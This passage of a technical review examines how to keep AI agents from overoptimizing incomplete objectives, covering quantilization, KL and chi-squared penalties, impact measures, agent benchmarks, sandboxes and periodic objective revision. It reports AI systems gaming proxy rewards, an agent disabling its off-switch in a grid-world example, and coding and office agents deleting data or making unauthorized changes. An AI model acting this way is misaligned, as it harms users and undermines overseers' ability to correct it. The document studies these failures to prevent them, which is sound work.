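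In the delivery example, when the agent stops depends heavily on the bound. The proxy rises at 58 percent of its maximum rate along the whole path. The angle between the proxy and the direction that most improves U is 2 degrees at the start, 35 degrees at x = 2 and 86 degrees at x = 3, because safety matters more as it runs out. If the company measured the angle at the start and used 2 degrees as its bound, it would never stop the agent. With any bound above about 35 degrees, it would stop the agent before the first step. The rule assumes a fixed angle, so a company whose priorities shift as the agent works still has to measure true utility along the way.

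### Choosing from the best of ordinary behavior

If people already do the job acceptably, their behavior can serve as a base policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's behavior. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent meant to make money on the stock market. If its utility function covers only the winnings, a maximizer has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

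Deriving the bound on harm takes three steps. Carey (2019) states the second as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

1. The quantilizer ranks actions by proxy score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's choices. It picks among them in the same proportions as the base policy.
2. An action that the base policy takes with probability D(a) therefore has a probability of at most D(a) ÷ q.
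3. Multiply both sides by the harm the action does, which must not be negative, and add up over all actions. The expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

Suppose the delivery company's dispatchers choose a plan each day. On 80 percent of days the plan leads to (1, 1, 4), and on 19.99 percent to (2, 2, 2). Once in 10,000 days, they make a terrible mistake and choose a plan that leads to (6, 6, −6). If that plan counts as a harm of 1 and the others as 0, the dispatchers' expected harm is 0.0001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. It reaches that limit here because the terrible plan has the highest proxy score.

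| Fraction q | Chance of the terrible plan | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the dispatchers) | 0.0001 | −0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.0005 | −0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.44 |
| 0.0001 (always the top plan) | 1 | −403 |

Setting q = 0.01 leaves the company much worse off than its dispatchers did because the terrible plan is so bad, even though a harm of 0.01 may sound acceptable. The best choice is q = 0.2. To find it, the company needs a rough idea of how often the base policy goes badly wrong and how much harm that does.

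The risk also grows with use. Over 100 days, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one terrible plan, compared with 1 percent for the dispatchers. Quantilizing whole plans is safer than quantilizing each step separately, because over three successive steps the separate approach can make a harmful sequence 100³, or a million, times as likely as it is with the dispatchers.

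The bound assumes that the proxy leaves out harms but not large benefits. Carey proves that if the proxy leaves out both, and neither has a limit, only exact imitation of the base policy still has a guarantee. We can then infer little about the top-scoring fraction from good average behavior, because hidden benefits outside that fraction may offset hidden harm within it.

Carey compared quantilizers with ordinary reinforcement learning and with imitation in three simulated tasks: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better with the robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in pinball. The guarantee applied only in pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms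 baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong. One likely reason the quantilizers fell short of imitation is that the agents learned from samples of human play and only approximated the distribution that the guarantee covers.

A designer who knows how often the reward signal is wrong can calculate a reward threshold for the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward meets the threshold. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share of states with corrupted rewards. The designer has to get that share from another source. If it is 1 percent, the agent should choose at random among states with an observed reward of at least 0.9.

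### A penalty for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a penalty instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgments. The language model as it was before this training is the base policy. The training objective is

expected proxy reward − β × KL,

where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(P ÷ P₀) over the new policy's choices. P and P₀ are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to a choice. A larger β keeps the agent closer to the base policy.

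The best policy under this objective multiplies each base probability by e^(proxy ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the delivery company, the terrible plan scores 12 and the usual one 2, so the odds of the terrible plan against the usual one grow by a factor of e^(10 ÷ β). The terrible plan's probability rises from 0.01 percent to 0.026 percent with β = 10, 1.1 percent with β = 2, and 49 percent with β = 1. Expected utility is below the dispatchers' −0.72 at every value of β. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 did better because it uses only the ranking of plans, so an absurdly high score gives a plan no more probability than a merely good one.

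*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more hopeful result about this kind of penalty. Its Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, concerns agents whose proxy contains very little information about the true reward. For any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within the budget and a level of optimization pressure (1/β in the formula above) at which the agent does better than V₀, the best that a policy chosen without information can achieve. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so that the agent has something to choose between.

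The theorem establishes that a suitable combination of proxy and optimization pressure exists, but not that the designer's own proxy has a safe level of pressure. The dispatchers' plans show that there may be no safe level for a given proxy and base policy. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right pressure or show how large the improvement would be.

### Small departures with large errors

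A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the agent very close to the base policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and examine how often the base policy produces very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero.

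Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. The table compares two kinds of tail. In each row, the rare outputs add at least 10 to the average proxy reward.

| Size t of the error | How often the agent produces it | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

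With the heavy tail, larger errors are less likely under the base policy, but the agent needs them so much less often that the penalty approaches zero while the gain stays the same. With the light tail, the penalty is always about 10.

Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when the proxy reward grows without limit but true utility ends up no higher than under the base policy. This is milder than the ruin in the delivery example, because the optimization is wasted but need not make things worse. They also prove that if the error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty. However, they think real errors probably aren't independent of true utility.

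In tests on tens of thousands of texts, two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave scores that looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. A separate search found inputs that the larger model scored unusually highly, but using the best one 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. An agent could reach the same divergence by generating about 1.7 million ordinary answers and choosing the best, which would raise the reward far more. These models therefore did not have the heavy-tail problem, although rewards based on money, clicks or other real-world quantities may well have it. Even then, training might not find the bad policies that the theorem describes, and putting an upper limit on the reward rules them out.

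### Penalizing rare behavior more heavily

The strength of a penalty should depend on how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures a proxy's quality by its correlation r with the true reward, over the states and actions that the base policy encounters. It defines a correlated proxy as one with r above zero.

Instead of KL they use the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², which is the average of (P ÷ P₀) − 1 over the new policy's behavior. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

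true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. To see why, treat the proxy as r parts true reward and √(1 − r²) parts error, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new policy can't raise the average of such a quantity by more than √χ². In the worst case the error has risen by that much, and the true reward accounts for whatever remains of the proxy's gain.

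If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1, then the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the agent may have done harm. The designer can calculate this bound without observing the true reward again, as long as r is right.

A chi-squared penalty penalizes behavior that used to be rare more heavily than a KL penalty does. Both divergences average a value over the agent's actions, and for an action that has become 1,000 times as likely, that value is 6.9 in KL and 999 in chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example above, KL fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the errors grew, while chi-squared would rise from 100,000 to 100 million. The trick that defeats a KL penalty doesn't work against a chi-squared penalty, provided the error has a finite variance.

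Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to occupancy measures, whereas RLHF applies it to the choice of each action. The two versions are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for an agent that takes many steps. For example, an insulin controller in their experiments gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

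The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
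| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that vehicles already on the highway could move freely. The chi-squared penalty prevented hacking in every experiment, but its advantage over KL is less consistent. The difference for the language model is smaller than the variation between runs, and the best result in the pandemic simulation, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states. The table also reports each method at its best penalty strength, which a designer would need to measure true reward to identify.

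A correlation estimated from past plans can be wrong. If the delivery company examined 1,000 days of its dispatchers' plans, there would be a 90 percent chance that the terrible plan never appeared. The company would then calculate a correlation of 1, since the higher proxy score goes with higher utility in the other two plans. With the terrible plan included at its true frequency, the correlation is about −0.08, so the proxy doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

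### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments to serve as proxies.

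Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (β is no longer the penalty strength), and R is zero at the start. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

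Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and worked much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

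Best-of-n can only choose an answer that is among its n samples, so the probability that it chooses a given answer is at most n times that answer's probability under the base policy. The quantilizer's bound therefore holds with n in place of 1/q, and a designer can limit optimization pressure simply by limiting the number of samples.

Other work from the same period linked reward hacking to the agent's power. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, and Karwowski and colleagues report that most of these proxies led to reward hacking. Behavior can also change abruptly. In their own two-state example, Karwowski and colleagues show that once the angle between proxy and true reward passes a threshold, training ends at an entirely different policy. A smooth curve for one system is therefore weak evidence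 that there will be warning before another fails.

Later measurements support the basic shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. With quality judged by GPT-4, it finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

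The evidence for current models is thinner. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiments as its closest empirical precedent, and notes that they produced no explicit law for the amount of preference data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews results by model size. It cites the same comparison of two policy sizes, and a finding that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimizes less than one with 1 billion when trained without a separate reward model. These results come from small models that write single answers, so they don't establish where the peak lies, or whether the curve stays smooth, for a much larger agent that uses tools over many steps. A designer of such an agent should measure its curve directly, with an evaluation that training does not use.

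### The cost in usefulness

Every limit reduces what the agent can achieve. In the traffic and glucose simulations from the experiments on correlated proxies, agents trained with the chi-squared penalty improved on the base policy about 85 percent as much as agents trained on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation, they improved 11 percent as much.

Limiting optimization loses the most value on the tasks where people most want help from a capable agent. A quantilizer never chooses a plan that the base policy would not produce, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite for any policy that does. A base policy drawn from human researchers may give almost no probability to the steps that lead to a new drug. The designer can broaden the base policy, but this also admits behavior that nobody has checked. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an agent's capabilities limits the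 value it can produce, and they list how to reduce the risk without losing that value as an open problem.

These penalties depend on how unusual a behavior is, not on how much harm it does, so a new delivery route that saves ten minutes and harms nobody can get the same penalty as one that runs through a playground.

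## Restricting the agent's effects on what the objective omits

A designer can restrict what the agent changes instead of penalizing unusual behavior. The delivery company, for example, could let its agent improve speed and reliability only in ways that leave pedestrian safety unchanged.

### Holding the omitted attributes constant

Proposition 2 in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows that this prevents overoptimization if the proxy is suitable. Let r stand for the values of the rewarded attributes and k for the values of the omitted ones, which start at k₀. The designer uses the proxy P(r) = U(r, k₀), which is true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. If the agent keeps k equal to k₀, then in every state it visits

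U(r, k) = U(r, k₀) = P(r).

This proves the proposition: any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

Suppose the company starts at (0, 2, 4), where deliveries are safe and reliable but very slow. Its proxy is

P = −(e^(−s₁) + e^(−s₂) + e^(−4)),

and the agent must keep safety at 4. This leaves 2 units of the budget for speed and reliability. The agent moves resources from reliability to speed, which is scarcer, until it reaches (1, 1, 4). The proxy and U both rise from −1.154 to −0.754.

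The agent then stops, although U is −0.406 at the best feasible state, (2, 2, 2). Reaching that state requires giving up two units of safety, which the restriction blocks even though the company would welcome the trade. If the company had started at (1, 1, 4), as in the earlier examples, the agent could not have improved anything. In the model, combining the restriction with repeated revision of the objective removes this loss.

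The company also needs the right proxy for speed and reliability. If it rewarded s₁ + s₂, every way of dividing the 2 units would score the same, including (−6, 8, 4), where U is −403.

If a company can name and measure safety, it is simpler to add safety to the objective or require a safety level of at least 2, which would let the agent reach the best state. The restriction matters most for attributes that nobody has listed, and those are the hardest to hold constant. An agent cannot literally leave everything else unchanged, since even a robot crossing a room wears down the carpet and uses electricity. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* acknowledges that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

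### Relative reachability

An *impact measure* estimates how much an agent has changed the world without relying on a list of what matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a measure from the agent's reward:

reward − β × (deviation from a baseline state).

They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. But the reward for saving time by walking through a vase is too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

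Their measure of deviation relies on *reachability*, written R(x; y), which is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the best route takes N steps, R is γᴺ, averaged over chance, where γ is at most 1. When γ is 1, R is the probability that the agent can get there at all. *Relative reachability* is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

It therefore measures how many states the agent has put out of reach, or made harder to reach, compared with the baseline.

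Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else can change. The room has four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. If the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5 with γ = 1. If it breaks both, it loses three of the four states and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, would give a penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

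The improvement is limited. By the same calculation, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is almost 1, only twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. But people would then have to supply some of the information about values that the measure was meant to make unnecessary.

Relative reachability also protects only the possibility of restoring things. In the delivery example, the agent can always move resources back from speed to safety, so with γ = 1 the penalty is zero everywhere, even at (6, 6, −6). Injuring a pedestrian is irreversible, but it adds to the penalty only if the agent's model of the world includes the injury.

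### What to compare the world with

The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a hungry customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

A second option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, undoing the change the designer wanted.

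The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids both problems. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, so it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed harm, such as placing a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later, the designer has to simulate both futures for some time.

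This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. The delivery company would have this problem with any agent that steers a vehicle. The company could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

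### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. A broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase, and one of those might be the goal the designer should have specified. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can even be random. For auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could go on to collect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

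penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

adjusted reward = R − λ × (penalty ÷ scale).

Here R is the ordinary reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the agent could collect 10 under each by doing nothing. An action that would let it collect 4 under one and 11 under the other has a penalty of 6 + 1 = 7 and a scale of 20. With λ = 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the action subtracts 0.23 from the agent's reward.

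The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because the designer must be able to correct the agent. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve more under almost any goal by avoiding the shutdown, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it for doing so. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every difference can also impede changes that people want.

The penalty can stop the agent from completing its task. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could collect nothing under any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale, and the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but this works only if the designer notices side effects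 before they do serious damage.

The penalty can also understate delayed effects. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that disables its off-switch should incur a penalty of about 250, the value of staying active indefinitely. If the calculation looks only one step ahead, the penalty is 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch one step later. Simulating both choices further ahead corrects this.

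Both papers tested their methods in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did not interfere with the sushi, put the vase back, or push a box into a corner. Turner and colleagues used five tasks. Their method achieved the best outcome in all five, relative reachability with the never-acted baseline did so in three, and an agent without a penalty did so in two. As few as five random auxiliary rewards produced cautious behavior. But the agents that did best had perfect models of very small worlds, and computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger worlds.

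*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer would no longer have to guess λ, although someone presumably still has to recognize an outcome as undesirable for it to count towards the rate.

### What current agents change without being asked

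Language-model agents now work with mailboxes, files and live servers, where nobody can list every possible state. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents make changes the user did not authorize.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an incomplete objective directly. It pairs full instructions for 48 computer tasks with versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The constraints included which data the agent could access and which actions needed approval. The researchers ran five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls.

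| Constraints in the instructions | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Removing the constraints from the instructions made no real difference to how often agents finished the task, but almost every run then broke at least one of them. A designer who looked only at completion rates would have missed these violations. The test's design partly explains the result, because each task gave the agent access to restricted tools and the scoring applied limits that the agent had not been told about. A person might not have guessed all of these limits either. The agents also rarely asked for clarification. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every run in which an agent did ask had gone as well as a fully instructed one, compliance in the last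 row would have risen only to 9.4 percent.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on software and server maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. Five combinations of model and harness worked without asking for confirmation. Depending on the combination, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. The abstract gives a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 percent, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

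Vague targets caused the most errors. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents did what the user wanted and nothing more in 67.9 percent of the runs in which they acted, compared with 8.6 percent for the vaguest targets. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent), so a designer can't count on an agent to become more careful as the stakes rise. Most of the instructions were vague by design, and some of the services were simulated, so these rates do not predict how often accidents happen in ordinary use.

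Rates were lower for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of the changes the user had authorized. The models made changes outside this list in 15.2 percent of runs, ranging from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. For example, an agent might reply to a customer as instructed but also comment on a linked internal ticket.

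The paper also reports unauthorized changes in 12.8 percent of successful runs, but this includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the scoring counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. Among clear requests, the figure is 4.1 percent. The benchmark doesn't measure whether an unauthorized change did any harm, and some of its boundaries are debatable. Three independent annotators reviewed a sample and reached a clear majority on 78 changes, agreeing with the scoring on 72 of them.

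OpenAI warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete data, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid this. On OpenAI's test for avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. If the score is the share of cases that the model handled safely, GPT-5.3-Codex still failed about one in eight of the cases OpenAI chose.

According to nocode.tech, the system card for the later GPT-5.6 Sol attributes misaligned behavior partly to the model's assuming that "actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". This is consistent with the AM-Bench results. The assumption is especially dangerous when an objective is incomplete, because the agent treats any harm that nobody thought to prohibit as allowed.

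### Permissions, sandboxes and confirmation

A designer can also limit an agent's effects from outside, without relying on its judgment. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such limits raise the lowest values that the attributes omitted from the objective can reach.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which the agent can work without affecting anything outside it. OpenAI describes a version of its Codex coding agent that runs in a container loaded with the user's code and loses internet access after setup. The user inspects the result before exporting it. Sandboxing is the practical restriction closest to Proposition 2, because it holds everything outside the container constant, including what nobody thought to list. It offers no protection once the user accepts a bad change, and it can't be used for tasks that require the agent to affect the outside world while it works.

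The blog post *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes how users of GPT-5.6 Sol lost files or a production database, and says that none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval settings in place. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cases come from users who chose to report them, and the number of people using each setting is unknown.

*Permissions* limit which tools and data an agent can use. A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a forbidden list covers only dangers that someone foresaw. An assistant that can read a calendar but not edit it can't cancel the wrong meeting if it misunderstands a request, but it also can't cancel a meeting when the user wants it to.

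Requests for confirmation let a person decide case by case. In a follow-up experiment on 115 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed three models to ask for confirmation. Unauthorized changes fell by 52 to 71 percent, and task success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a preview of each change lowered task success less, but it clearly reduced unauthorized changes for only one model. Both were prompt instructions, so they worked only as far as the model followed them, whereas a tool that cannot run without approval does not depend on the model's compliance.

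Confirmation also depends on people reading what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, but people who approve without reading would also produce a high figure. Asking less often and about more serious matters should help. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved when an agent works on shared systems, and requiring confirmation for broad or irreversible actions. The agent should not decide when to ask, because in their experiments agents asked more often when the target was unclear but hardly more often when a mistake would spread.

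Some agents act too quickly for any of this. A delivery robot can't wait for approval before each action, and it shares the pavement with people it might hurt. The company can still fit a motor that can't exceed walking pace. This limits the danger to pedestrians whatever the objective leaves out, though it also makes the robot slow on empty streets.

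## Revising the objective while the agent works

Holding pedestrian safety constant kept the delivery company from making a trade it would have welcomed. The company could instead let safety fall a little, check the result, and give the agent a new objective before safety falls too far. This works only if the company checks often enough, knows what to look for, and has an agent that accepts correction.

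### Checking at fixed intervals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* adds regular checks to its model. Every δ units of time, the human sees everything the agent has done so far and then sends a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the agent off. The agent starts optimizing any new proxy from the current state, and it changes nothing while it is off.

The checks alone guarantee nothing, and by Proposition 3, a human who wants the best worst-case outcome should switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero. The model requires only that the proxy score rise, so the agent may raise a rewarded attribute by a tiny amount while an omitted one collapses, however short the interval between checks. In the delivery example, if deliveries became very slightly faster while safety fell from 4 to −5, U would be about −149 at the first check.

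Even a floor protects less against such an agent. In the earlier example, a safety floor of 1 kept U at −0.53, but if the agent wastes the three units it takes from safety, the company ends up at about (1, 1, 1), where U is −1.10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which does not waste resources. It moves to a state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. The agent can still reduce safety, but only to increase speed or reliability. Some current agents, such as the office assistant that added an unrequested comment to an internal ticket, don't meet this assumption.

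If the agent is efficient, Theorem 3 gives a way to choose the proxy. The human rewards the J attributes with the highest sensitivities (the gain in true utility per unit of resources), and the proxy is true utility with all other attributes fixed at their present values. If every rewarded attribute has a strictly higher sensitivity than every omitted one, any efficient change that raises the proxy and stays close enough to the current state also raises true utility.

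To see why, choose a number α that is lower than the sensitivity of every rewarded attribute and higher than that of every omitted one. Each unit of resources moved from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one then adds more than α to utility and removes less than α. The net gain is proportional to the amount moved. The sensitivities change as resources move, but the error from treating them as constant grows with the square of the amount, so a small enough move still increases utility.

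At (1, 1, 4), speed and reliability are the two most sensitive attributes, so the company rewards them. Suppose the company checks each time x has risen by 0.5, and the agent again follows the path (x, x, 6 − 2x).

| x | Sensitivity of speed and reliability | Sensitivity of safety | True utility U | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.754 | Rewards speed and reliability |
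| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.496 | Keeps the same two |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.406 | Switches the agent off |

The company stops at the best feasible state. If it had checked only after x rose by 2, it would have found the agent at x = 3, with U at −1.10, below the starting value. Smaller misjudgments reduce U only slightly. With a check after every 0.6 increase in x, the agent would overshoot to x = 2.2, where U is −0.424.

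Proposition 4 turns this into a limit on how fast the agent can change the world between checks. If checks are a time δ apart, an agent that changes the world at a rate below ε can't move it further than εδ between them. Improvement is guaranteed if every state within that distance lies in the region from Theorem 3. If x rises by 0.05 an hour, the company can check every ten hours. An agent four times as fast would reach x = 3 in that time, so the company would have to check four times as often.

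The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. With two rewarded attributes out of three, such a tie occurs only at the best state. But if the company could reward only one attribute, it would have no guarantee even at the start, where speed and reliability are tied. An agent rewarded for speed alone might take half a unit from reliability and leave safety unchanged, reaching (1.5, 0.5, 4), where U is −0.85.

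### Combining revision with fixed attributes

Proposition 5 combines the checks with the restriction from the previous section. At each check, the human rewards the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. This process converges to the best feasible state if U has diminishing or constant returns (U is concave) and the marginal cost of each attribute does not fall as that attribute grows (C is convex).

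In the delivery example, speed and reliability tie for most sensitive at the start, so the company can pick either. Suppose it picks speed and lets the agent finish each trade before the next check.

| Check | The agent trades between | New state | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1, 1, 4) | −0.754 |
| 1 | Speed and safety | (2.5, 1, 2.5) | −0.532 |
| 2 | Reliability and safety | (2.5, 1.75, 1.75) | −0.430 |
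| 3 | Speed and safety | (2.125, 1.75, 2.125) | −0.413 |
| 4 | Reliability and safety | (2.125, 1.9375, 1.9375) | −0.408 |

Utility continues to rise towards −0.406 and never falls. The company doesn't have to time its checks carefully, because the attributes outside the proxy don't change between them. But it needs an agent that can hold those attributes constant.

All these results limit how many attributes the proxy can include at one time, but not what the human knows. To choose the proxy, the company has to compare the sensitivity of safety with that of speed at every check, which it couldn't do if it had never thought about safety. Such a company might still notice that things had become worse overall and switch the agent off, if the damage was visible by then. Revision therefore helps most with attributes that people can judge but can't easily put into a reward, and much less with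 attributes that nobody has thought of.

### Who decides where the contract is silent

Economists have studied who should make the decisions that an agreement leaves open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the power to make these decisions *residual control rights* and define owning an asset as having these rights over it. If the power plant in the earlier example had owned the coal mine, it could have ordered low-ash coal as soon as ash turned out to matter. But a mine manager who doesn't own the mine gets less of the profit from improving it, and so has less reason to try. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize the theory, control should go to the side whose decisions outside the contract affect joint profit more.

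The case for giving control to the agent is weaker when the agent is an AI system, because it doesn't need a share of the profit to work hard. The human should therefore normally keep the right to revise the objective, except where decisions must be made too quickly for a person or depend on information only the agent can get.

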